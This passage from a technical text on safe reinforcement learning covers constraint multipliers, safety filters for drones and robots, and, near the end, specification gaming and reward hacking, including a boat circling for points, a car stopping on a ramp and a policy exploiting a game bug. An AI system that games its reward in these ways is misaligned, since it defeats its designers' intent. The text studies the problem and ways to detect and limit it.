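25 + 35(1 + ct)e^(−ct).

With c = 0.1, the target is about 51 at t = 10 and 32 at t = 30.

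The other change is an observer, which keeps a running estimate of everything that moves the cost apart from the multiplier, such as noise and changes in the policy. The multiplier then compensates for this estimate. The full rule is close to a PID rule applied to the distance from the moving target, with gains that depend on the observer. Any advantage over a well-tuned PID controller therefore has to come mainly from the moving target and from how the method sets its gains.

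Zhang and colleagues measured how much of training violated the limit in two simulated tasks, using four standard learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | Car pushing a box: ordinary / PID / ADRC | Race car driving to goals: ordinary / PID / ADRC |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68% / 62% / 42% | 81% / 72% / 47% |
| TRPO | 55% / 45% / 29% | 64% / 49% / 34% |
| TD3 | 81% / 70% / 41% | 75% / 73% / 71% |
| DDPG | 66% / 52% / 47% | 71% / 72% / 68% |

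ADRC has the lowest violation rate in every row of the table, but with TD3 and DDPG it barely lowered the rate for the race car. The paper's headline reduction of 74% is its best case. Even the lowest of these rates, 29%, would be far too high for training on hardware that a violation could damage.

With PPO on the race car, removing the moving target raised the method's violation rate from 33% to 65%, while PID's rate was 79%. The method still needs some tuning, because changing one of its gains from 0.01 to 1 in the same task raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%.

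Yu and colleagues trace the problem to the multiplier's own objective. If the policy is held fixed, the exact solution is a multiplier of zero when the average cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value when it is above. Updating the multiplier in small steps avoids that jump but introduces the lag. Their method instead computes a new multiplier each round from a smooth formula that also uses the cost of the most rewarding episodes in the batch, so the multiplier can rise before the average cost reaches the limit. If every episode had the same cost, the multiplier would start rising when that cost reached half the limit.

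On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit, the share of updates over the limit fell from 38.7% with the ordinary multiplier to 6.7% with the alternative. On the two-legged Walker2d, it fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. The alternative multiplier changed about ten times as much per update as the ordinary one. The cost can evidently stay steady without a steady multiplier, as long as the multiplier changes early enough.

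### When the average hides bad episodes

All these methods control the average cost, so a policy can meet the limit and still break it in many individual episodes. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured how often this happens. They trained a simulated car to drive to goals among hazards, with a cost limit of 25. With an ordinary multiplier, the average cost was 19.2, but 29% of episodes exceeded the limit, averaging 48.

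To fix this, they apply the multiplier to the excess over the limit, max(0, C − 25), where C is the total cost of an episode. Two episodes with costs of 10 and 40 meet a limit of 25 on the average cost, but their average excess is 7.5, so they fail a requirement that the excess be close to zero.

| Training | Return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
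| Limit on average cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% | 48 |
| Limit on excess, one policy for many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% | 31 |
| Limit on excess, trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33 |

Cutting the share of bad episodes from 29% to 9% took 9% off the return, and cutting it to 0.7% took off 18%.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

To keep each episode within its limit, a policy needs to observe how much of the limit it has already used. Suppose the drone comes to a shortcut that takes five steps inside the margin. It can take the shortcut and stay within the limit if it has all 10 permitted steps left, but not if it has two. A policy that observes only position and speed has to treat both cases alike.

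Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues published in 2022, adds the remaining budget to the observation and penalises the policy once the budget runs out. It aims to keep practically every episode within the limit. Simmer, a successor from the same year, changes the budget gradually during training. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also let the policy observe the budget, and they train it with random starting budgets so that an operator can choose the budget later without retraining.

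Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) show in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* that the form of the penalty determines which requirement the policy meets. For a limit of 10 steps and a penalty weight λ, their main options are:

| Total penalty for a flight over the limit | Flight with 12 violating steps | Flight with 40 | What it controls |
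|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every such flight | p | p | Probability of exceeding the limit |
| Proportional to the excess | 2λ | 30λ | Average excess |
| Unlimited | ∞ | ∞ | No flight may exceed the limit |

The best policy for a finite penalty is provably also the best policy under some cap on the probability of exceeding the safety limit or on the average excess, but the size of the penalty determines that cap. A designer who wants at most 5% of flights to exceed the limit must still find the penalty that achieves this.

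Jiang and colleagues do give a sufficient value for a penalty of λ times the flight's whole cost. To keep the probability below α, it is enough that

λ ≥ (best return without a limit − best return if no flight may exceed it)/(α × limit).

If the two returns differ by 40 points, the limit is 10 and α is 0.05, a λ of 80 is enough. Every flight over the limit then loses more than 800 points, so if 5% of flights exceeded it, the average loss would be more than the 40-point difference. A smaller λ may also be enough.

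Their formulas divide each penalty by γᵗ to cancel the discounting. At γ = 0.99, this multiplies a penalty at step 1,000 by about 23,000, which explains the huge penalties in De Lellis and colleagues' pendulum experiment.

Adding the budget to the state does not guarantee safety once a network has to approximate the best policy. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, Sauté RL kept the average cost within the limit on all five running tasks, but on a harder task with camera images its average cost was 424 against a limit of 50. Sauté RL also requires the deployed controller to keep measuring its own violations. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out of the tests with a limit of zero, where the budget is gone at the first violation.

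If a limit must hold separately from each state, one multiplier for the whole task is too coarse. A network can output a different multiplier for each state, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this makes the oscillation worse. The network can also generalise from a hazard and penalise safe states nearby. The paper adds a penalty on the squared violation, which stabilises the learning of the multipliers.

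### Fixed penalties and learned multipliers compared

Yu and colleagues compare several methods on HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent chooses actions based on images from a first-person camera. One method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward, and another is PPO with an ordinary learned multiplier.

| Task, difficulty and limit | Fixed penalty: reward, cost | Learned multiplier: reward, cost |
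|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush, level 1, limit 5 | 28.2, 6.8 | 36.4, 5.3 |
| Remedy Rush, level 2, limit 5 | 0.01, 0.03 | 28.8, 5.7 |
| Precipice Plunge, level 1, limit 50 | 237.7, 0.7 | 147.2, 45.0 |
| Precipice Plunge, level 2, limit 50 | 162.0, 61.2 | 105.0, 52.4 |
| Detonator's Dilemma, level 3, limit 5 | 50.0, 19.8 | 19.3, 5.3 |

With the fixed penalty, costs ranged from almost zero to four times the limit. On level 2 of Remedy Rush, the agent trained this way avoided violations by collecting almost no reward. The learned multiplier kept the cost close to the limit, usually slightly above it. But on level 1 of Precipice Plunge, the fixed penalty gave a higher reward and a much lower cost. A learned multiplier decreases whenever the cost is below the limit, so training does not keep pushing the policy to be safer than required, even when extra safety would not reduce the reward.

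### Constrained policy optimisation and its rivals

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates at each update how small changes to the policy would affect return and cost. It then chooses the change with the highest estimated return among those that keep the estimated cost within the limit. It does not carry a multiplier over from round to round. If the estimates were exact, CPO would stay close to the limit throughout training.

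In practice, the estimates contain errors. In 2019, Ray and colleagues tested CPO on Safety Gym alongside versions of PPO and TRPO with simple learned multipliers, and those versions matched or beat CPO. They subtract a penalty from the reward but adjust its weight during training, so the result does not support using fixed penalties.

A 2026 comparison gives a more mixed picture. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, propose a multiplier method that adds an extra correction whenever the policy is over the limit. The effective multiplier is

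λ + α × (cost − limit)/(‖∇g‖² + ε),

where ‖∇g‖ measures how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the policy's parameters, α sets the strength of the correction, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With α = 0.3 and a cost 10 over the limit, the correction adds 3 if ‖∇g‖² is 1, but only 0.75 if it is 4. The correction is therefore strong where the cost is hard to change and gentle where a large step would overshoot. It vanishes once the policy meets the limit, so it does not change which policies solve the original problem.

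The table shows return and cost on their four navigation tasks, with a limit of 25.

| Task | CPO | PPO with ordinary multiplier | PPO with PID multiplier | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, goals | 22.6, 26.9 | 21.8, 22.0 | 6.4, 25.1 | 23.8, 23.7 |
| Simple robot, buttons | 7.0, 25.0 | 9.1, 24.1 | 1.4, 24.0 | 10.2, 24.4 |
| Car, goals | 26.7, 27.4 | 27.7, 26.8 | 6.2, 24.6 | 27.1, 24.0 |
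| Car, buttons | 0.9, 33.3 | 0.5, 25.8 | −1.4, 32.7 | 0.7, 23.4 |

CPO exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks, and the ordinary multiplier exceeded it on two, mostly by small amounts. CSPO met the limit on all four with little or no loss of return. On HalfCheetah, however, several older methods ran faster while staying within the limit. PID, for example, had a return of 2,798, compared with 2,008 for CSPO. CSPO also has a setting, α, that needs tuning. Belouadah and colleagues used 0.85 for running robots and 0.3 for navigation.

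On three of the four navigation tasks, PID kept the cost near the limit but lost most of the return. In Yu and colleagues' HASARD comparison, however, PID earned more reward than the ordinary multiplier in all 18 settings. This difference fits Zhang and colleagues' complaint that PID gains transfer poorly, and it makes any general ranking of these methods hard to trust.

### The starting multiplier

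Mani and colleagues found that the multiplier's starting value matters in practice. They trained policies with PID multipliers from several starting values and got different combinations of return and cost. With unlimited training, the starting value should matter little, because the updates would correct it.

Their own method, SHAPO, changes the policy update instead of the multiplier. It finds a small change to the policy's parameters that makes the penalised return worse, computes the direction of improvement from there, and applies it to the original policy. In a simplified case they analyse, this update gives more weight to rare unsafe actions and less to rare safe ones. SHAPO improved the combination of return and cost for every starting multiplier they tried. On Ant, where each fall counted as a violation, it also lowered the 95th percentile of cost per episode, so the worst episodes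 improved as well as the average. But the designer still has to choose the starting multiplier.

The starting multiplier matters even more when training is short. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. To avoid real collisions during training, the policy practises in video generated by another network. Training uses a limit of 0.2 on the average predicted probability of contact over the 16 riskiest steps. On one simulated task, the results depended heavily on the starting multiplier.

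| Starting multiplier | Task completed | Task completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

The step size explains much of this. With a step size of 0.05, the multiplier can fall by at most 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per update, even if the predicted cost is zero. Falling from 0.6 to 0.2 would take at least 40 updates, and training lasted only 20 to 100. In such a short run, the starting multiplier works much like a fixed weight. When the experimenters held the multiplier at 0.3, collision-free success fell only from 48% to 46%, while overall success rose from 60% to 68%.

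The selected policy had a predicted cost of 0.101, about half the limit. That prediction comes from generated video, and *SafeDojo* cautions that it does not prove the policy meets a cost limit in deployment. In tests on real robot arms, policies trained this way completed 76% of trials across five tasks, and 70% without a collision.

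## Enforcing a limit outside the reward

Penalties, weights and multipliers cannot stop a bad command once the drone is flying. A safety filter can, because it sits between the policy and the plant and changes any action that would break a limit. At each control step:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A model predicts what the action would do to the plant.
3. If the prediction is acceptable, the action goes through unchanged.
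4. Otherwise, the filter applies the acceptable action closest to the proposed one.

An acceptable action must also leave the plant in a state from which the filter can keep it safe, so the filter's safe set has to lie inside the viability kernel.

### A correction in one dimension

Many filters use the barrier condition, which appeared earlier as a possible reward term. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, state it in continuous time. In its simplest form it is

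dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where h is the remaining margin and α is now a rate per second. Suppose a drone flies straight at a wall, its velocity follows commands immediately, and h is its distance from the forbidden zone. Then h shrinks at the closing speed v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αh.

With α = 2, the drone may approach the edge from half a metre away at no more than 1 metre per second. If the policy proposes 1.5, the filter reduces it to 1. A hundredth of a second later the drone is 49 centimetres away, and the maximum is 0.98. The permitted speed keeps shrinking with the distance, so the drone never reaches the edge. If a gust pushes it 5 centimetres over, h becomes negative and the same condition requires it to back out at 0.1 metres per second or faster.

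The filter leaves motion along the wall alone. For a proposed velocity vector v, the nearest acceptable one is

v + (b − a·v)a/‖a‖², with b = −αh,

whenever a·v is below b. Here a is the gradient of h, which points in the direction that increases the margin fastest. If the policy proposes 1.5 metres per second towards the wall and 0.8 along it, then a·v = −1.5 and b = −1. The correction is 0.5 metres per second away from the wall, which leaves 1 towards it and 0.8 along it. This formula handles one limit and assumes that the drone can carry out any command. With several limits, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step.

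### The 2018 comparison with reward penalties

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learned the model for such a correction from data. For each limit, a small network estimated how much each component of the action would change a safety signal, such as the distance to a wall, over one step. Their "safety layer" then applied the same kind of formula, with the network's output in place of the gradient. They assumed that the action would need correcting for only one limit at a time.

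Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks. A ball had to follow a jumping target inside a box, in one dimension and in three, and a spaceship had to reach a fixed target in a corridor and in a diamond-shaped arena. Touching the boundary ended the episode. They trained agents using the DDPG algorithm with the task reward alone, with an added penalty near the boundary, or with the safety layer. The penalty was 1 point for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship, matching the highest task reward. They tried six widths for the penalised margin and used the best one for each task.

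| Task | No penalty | Best penalty margin | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, one dimension | Reasonable return, most violations | Better return, fewer violations | Highest return, fastest learning, no violations |
| Ball, three dimensions | Only the better runs learned, most violations | Better return, fewer violations | Highest return, fastest learning, no violations |
| Spaceship, both tasks | Did not learn | Highly negative returns | Learned very quickly, no violations |

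The safety layer prevented violations in all ten training runs of every task. With penalties, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every margin width, and the best width followed no pattern.

The comparison is incomplete because it varied the width of the margin but not the size of the penalty. A spaceship that spent two steps in the margin lost twice the reward for reaching the target, so the penalty may have discouraged it from exploring at all. The count of zero also leaves out the 1,000 episodes of random actions used to collect data for the safety layer in each task. Those episodes ended whenever the object crossed a limit.

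### What the reward still has to do

With a reliable filter, the reward no longer needs a failure penalty. It still has to describe the task, because the filter blocks only unsafe commands and won't stop a drone from hovering safely in a corner instead of doing its task. Preferences such as smooth flight or low energy use also stay in the reward.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this division of labour need not reduce performance. The paper's perfect filter changes an action only if that action could take the plant out of the viability kernel. If an algorithm finds the best policy for the filtered plant, that policy and the filter together earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails. The learner can still find the best never-failing policy, because it proposes only safe actions, which the filter passes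 unchanged. No other policy can earn more with the filter attached, because the filter keeps every policy from failing.

The theorem compares the result with the best safe policy, so the limit itself may still greatly reduce the return. It also assumes that training finds the best policy, that every episode starts inside the kernel and that the plant does not change over time.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. The first simulated each proposed action followed by a backup policy, and accepted the action only if the car could then stop safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The second used a network's estimate of danger and allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. With either filter, the final return was at least as high as without one. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares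 three other designs that depend on a backup controller.

The filter also removes information the policy could learn from. In the wall example, proposals of 1.5 and 3 metres per second both become 1 and earn the same reward, so the policy doesn't learn to prefer the slower one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the square of the correction. With a weight of 1, the penalties for the two proposals would be 0.25 and 4.

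In principle, this penalty doesn't change the best flight, because a policy can always propose the corrected action itself and produce the same motion without the penalty. But during training the policy adds random variation to its actions, so near a limit it incurs some penalties even if its average action is perfect. A large penalty weight can therefore teach it to stay further from the limit than necessary.

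### Training a drone with its filter

A policy trained without its safety filter may repeatedly issue commands that would break a limit, which the filter then has to correct. Engineers call the resulting jerky commands chattering. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) studied how to prevent this on a Crazyflie, the same kind of small drone as in the Caltech work.

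In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, and the maximum return was 250. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so tracking it perfectly would have violated them. The filter searched 20 steps ahead for a series of commands that led to a state where a simple controller could keep the drone safe.

The researchers changed training in three ways. The filter corrected every action, the reward lost α times the squared correction, and episodes started only from states that the filter could keep safe. For comparison, they also trained policies without a filter and subtracted β points for each violating step. *Safety Filtering While Training* reports these averages, with higher chattering figures meaning jerkier commands:

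| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Chattering with filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 83% |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67% |
| No filter, β = 1 | 199 | 207 | 3.2 | 75% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 | 0.2% |

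The filter made training much safer. The best policy trained with it scored only four points higher in final performance than the best one trained without it, with a standard deviation of about 14 for each. The policy trained with the filter also chattered more.

The policy trained at α = 1 scored 214 points with its filter and 31 without it, evidently because it had come to depend on the corrections. Removing the filter did not lower the average return at α = 10. However, the drone broke limits without the filter under every policy in the study, and under none of them with it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping the filter.

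The filter made each training step about five times slower. The fastest-learning unfiltered policy needed 1.8 times as many steps to pass 200 points as the fastest filtered one, but the filtered policy still took nearly three times as long in simulation. The trade-off would be better on hardware, where steps run in real time and crashes cause damage.

In flights of a real Crazyflie, again with the filter on, the policy trained at α = 1 averaged 316 points out of 375. A policy trained with neither filter nor penalty scored 264, while one trained with β = 1 scored 312 and flew more smoothly. A simple violation penalty therefore gave most of the final benefit, but with more violations during training.

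Other tasks show a larger benefit from training with the filter. In *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car circling between walls earned a return of 19.2 when its policy was trained with the filter and 9.0 when the filter was added only after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses its filter in both training and deployment, so that the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

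### Removing the filter after training

Some designers want to remove the filter before deployment. It takes computing time, and it needs accurate measurements of a plant that may have only noisy sensors. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, therefore use a filter during training and also add a barrier term to the reward:

r_cbf = min(a·v − b, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

Here v is the proposed velocity and v_safe the filtered one. The first part penalizes breaking the barrier condition, and the second subtracts up to one point for the size of the correction. For the drone that proposes 1.5 metres per second when 1 is allowed, the two parts are −0.5 and −0.63 at σ = 0.5. In their navigation task, Yang and colleagues multiply the term by 100, so this proposal would lose 113 points. The penalty for approaching too fast therefore dominates the reward, since the robot can earn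 at most 20 points for progress in one step and loses only 1 for a collision.

They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Success with filter at deployment | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
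| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with the filter alone did worse when the filter was removed than a policy trained without one. The barrier reward fixed most of this. Adding the filter to the barrier reward raised unfiltered success by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. The filter's contribution was clearer when random disturbances affected the robot's velocity, where the combination scored 91.7% and the barrier reward alone scored 87.6%. The filter also sped up learning and prevented violations during training. The experiment did not include a larger collision penalty, so it does not show how much of the barrier reward's advantage a simpler penalty could match.

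Keeping the filter at deployment still cut failures from 7.3% to 1.0%. Yang and colleagues nevertheless deployed a policy without the filter on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The robot steered around obstacles when commanded to walk into them and climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without the barrier method stumbled. These were demonstrations and do not give a failure rate.

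Safety is harder to learn when several robots share a space. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) point out that a good filter keeps near-collisions out of the training data, so the policy has no experience of the states where it most needs to act correctly. They therefore generate such states artificially and train the policy to imitate the filter's actions in them. In ordinary training, the policy also learns from the corrected actions instead of its own unsafe proposals.

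In their hardest setting, three simulated robots crossed an area with four obstacles, with no filter at deployment. SAC is a standard learning algorithm.

| Training | Episodes with a collision | Robots that reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with filter | 98.3% | 100% |
| CBF-RL | 44.0% | 11.4% |
| Imitating the filter near collisions | 0% | 93.4% |

CBF-RL did much better with a single robot, colliding in at most 4% of episodes. In a crowd, every route passes close to something, so its barrier reward discouraged the robots from reaching their goals. Gadipudi and colleagues built their version of CBF-RL on SAC, whereas the original used PPO, so the original might perform differently. In 17 of 18 flights with real Crazyflies, their own policies brought every drone to its goal without contact.

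They also prove a bound for robots that control their velocity directly. If a policy never exceeds the permitted approach speed by more than ν, it can cross the edge of the safe set by at most ν/α. In the wall example, with α = 2, a policy that exceeds the permitted speed by at most 0.1 metres per second can go at most 5 centimetres past the edge, however long it flies. A designer can include that distance in the safety margin.

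### Models, brakes and caution

A filter's reliability depends on the accuracy of its model. The Crazyflie filter assumed a maximum difference between the predicted and actual next state. In experiments with the real drone, the largest measured difference was 0.127, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the assumed maximum at 0.052 because the measurements contained many outliers. They also let the filter exceed limits slightly, with a penalty, when it could not find a solution within them. Both choices helped the drone fly, but because of them, the mathematical guarantee no longer covers every case.

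Actuator limits can make a filter fail even when its model is otherwise correct. The drone from the discussion of viability needs 0.9 metres to stop from 3 metres per second. A filter that uses only the distance to the wall, with α = 4, allows that speed until the drone is 0.75 metres away. By then the drone cannot stop in time, and the filter has no acceptable action left. With α = 1 the drone has to start slowing down 3 metres from the wall, which is safe but wastes time. A barrier function that includes braking distance avoids both problems, if the designer knows how hard the drone can brake.

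Zhang and colleagues measured the same effect on a simulated object with limited acceleration, whose reward encouraged it to leave the safe region. With a filter that ignored the acceleration limit, no run stayed safe at α = 3. At α = 0.5, 99.95% of runs stayed safe, but the return was −241, lower than the −219 achieved with a barrier function that accounted for the limit.

Their tests on a simulated humanoid show how caution reduces performance in a more complicated machine. The robot had to follow walking commands without entering a zone that represented a person. The filters in the middle four rows modeled the robot as a point that could change velocity instantly.

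| Filter | Episodes without entering the zone | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 2,428 |
| α = 5 | 94.8% | 2,373 |
| α = 1 | 99.7% | 2,362 |
| α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |

At α = 0, the filter forbids any command that brings the robot closer to the zone, which reduces the return by 14%. FAITH learns from experience how far each action would eventually lead the robot into the zone, and it trains the walking policy together with the filter. It achieved the same safety with only a 3% loss of return. It needs no equations for the robot, but it has no formal guarantee because of learning errors.

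FAITH also handles cases where no safe action exists. Its filter network is trained to minimise the size of the correction plus a large weight times the predicted intrusion beyond the limit. When every action would break the limit, it therefore favours the smallest violation. When Zhang and colleagues pushed the simulated robot hard, it fell away from the zone instead of keeping its balance. FAITH kept the robot out of the zone in 85.5% of episodes, barely more than the 84.5% for the most cautious simple filter, and its return was about a third lower because the robot fell more readily.

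## How controllers exploit a badly specified reward

A safety filter enforces only the limits its designer gave it. Within those limits, the policy still learns whatever earns the most reward, which may not be what the designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The bicycle that rode in circles is one example, and Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 others.

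The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a policy trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The policy steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but on average the policy scored 20% more than human players.

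The learning algorithm worked well in that race, since it found a better way to score than people had. Specification gaming therefore differs from ordinary training failures, such as a robot arm getting stuck in a poor policy. More training may fix that kind of failure, but it tends to make gaming worse.

### A wrong weight, a missing term and a poor proxy

A reward can contain all the right terms and still have the wrong weights. Liu, Price and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Blimp Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated helium blimp to fly to a target and hover there. Its reward at each step was

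r = r_success + 0.95 r_track + 0.05 r_action.

The success term is 1 whenever the blimp is within a set distance of the target, and the action term penalises motor use. Near the target, the tracking term is −0.3|z| − 0.7|l|, where z is the altitude error and l the horizontal distance, both scaled to between −1 and 1. The largest altitude error therefore lowers the reward by only 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 points, much less than the 1 point for being close. Farther out, the weight on altitude drops from 0.3 to 0.1.

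In one test, the blimp started 30 metres above the target's altitude and some distance to the side. It flew towards the target, drifted slowly nearby while collecting rewards for success and tracking, and then sank to 25 metres below the target before the policy brought it back up. Drifting saved motor use and kept the blimp in the rewarded zone for longer. Liu and colleagues had first blamed a smaller altitude error on too little training, but further training made the results worse. They suggest weighting altitude more heavily but did not test this. The reward for staying near the target also taught the blimp to slow down about 40 metres away, where a wind of 4 metres per second could blow it off course even though its motors were strong enough to resist.

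Adjusting weights does not help if the reward leaves out something essential. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face without stacking the blocks. A fuller reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

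A reward can also measure a proxy for what the designer cares about. In a traffic simulation from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), a policy controls a car that has to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The designer wants short journeys but rewards a high average speed. The policy learns to stop the car on the ramp, which keeps the average speed high because the more numerous cars on the highway don't have to slow down for it.

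A hypothetical example with ten cars on the highway and one on the ramp shows how stopping the ramp car can raise the average speed. If the car merges, all eleven travel at 20 metres per second and cover a kilometre in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other ten travel at 25 metres per second, so the average speed rises to 22.7. Those ten now cover the kilometre in 40 seconds, but once the stopped car has waited ten minutes, the average journey time is 91 seconds and still growing. The stopped car's effect on average speed is limited because its speed cannot fall below zero, but its wait can increase the average journey time indefinitely.

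### More capable controllers, lower true reward

The merging car was one of nine test cases in which Pan and colleagues deliberately gave a policy a flawed reward. They trained policies on this proxy reward and then scored them on a "true" reward that represented what the designer wanted. In the three simulations besides traffic, policies tightened or relaxed social distancing during a COVID epidemic, dosed insulin every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and flew a plane over a river in the Atari game Riverraid.

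"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts the flaws into three kinds. Misweighting gives a term in the reward the wrong weight. An ontological error represents the same goal with different quantities from those in the true reward, which covers both poor proxies and some missing terms. An error of scope measures the right quantity in only part of the system, such as traffic speed near one junction. The table shows how the true reward changed as the policy networks grew.

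| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | Kind | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed instead of journey time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too small a penalty for illness | Misweighting | No | No |
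| COVID | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of financial cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Only one of the four wrong weights did harm, compared with four of the five other flaws. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because a slightly wrong weight still penalises the unwanted behaviour, whereas a missing term does not.

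Pan and colleagues varied the networks' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and, in the five harmful cases, less true reward. In the merging task, small networks let the car join the highway, which slowed traffic slightly, but networks above a certain size stopped the car altogether. An engineer who tested only small networks would have seen good results and no sign of this change.

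Capabilities other than network size also mattered. In traffic, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the policy better information about infections and slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, larger networks did not reveal a problem with the reward that put too little weight on smooth movement, but long training eventually lowered the true reward. Checking a reward against only one kind of capability may therefore miss a problem that another would reveal.

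Some of these failures depend on what counts as the true reward. The larger COVID policies imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible illness lose political support, but a health official might welcome the result. Their larger insulin policies reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger policies increased insulin use beyond the point where it paid for itself, which is a failure only if the aim is to save money. The stopped car is a clearer failure, because hardly anyone would defend leaving its passengers on the ramp.

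More capability does not always do harm. In the game Riverraid, a reward with a shooting penalty favoured staying alive without firing. Larger networks flew better under this reward and also scored more points. But some policies exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, so they collected the survival reward without flying.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

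Most of these proxies seemed reasonable at first. Pan and colleagues found that proxy and true reward were positively correlated in every simulation except the merging task with speed as the proxy, but true reward could fall even where the two were correlated. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking, another name for this kind of gaming, on the idea that a correlation can hold for ordinary behaviour and then disappear.

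One definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, such as an imitation of human drivers. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This excludes rewards unrelated to the goal and mediocre policies that still improve on the base. Among human drivers, high average speeds usually go with short journeys, so speed qualifies as a proxy. The correlation breaks down when a car stops on a ramp indefinitely, which people hardly ever do.

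This suggests a remedy: optimise the proxy but penalise the policy for visiting situations that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the difference using each policy's occupancy measure μ, which gives the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. The chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the base is

χ² = E[μ_new/μ_base − 1],

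averaged over the situations the new policy visits. If it visits only half of the base policy's situations, each twice as often, χ² is 1. If it visits only a fifth of them, each five times as often, χ² is 4.

They prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r,

where each gain is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation. With χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The theorem applies only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does.

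In practice, they train a second network to tell the two policies' experience apart, use its output to estimate the ratio of the occupancy measures, and subtract a penalty based on that estimate from the proxy reward. A simpler method penalises differences between the actions the two policies would choose in the same state. The table compares the median true returns, in thousands, from five training runs.

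| Training | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward alone | −57.4 | −599 |
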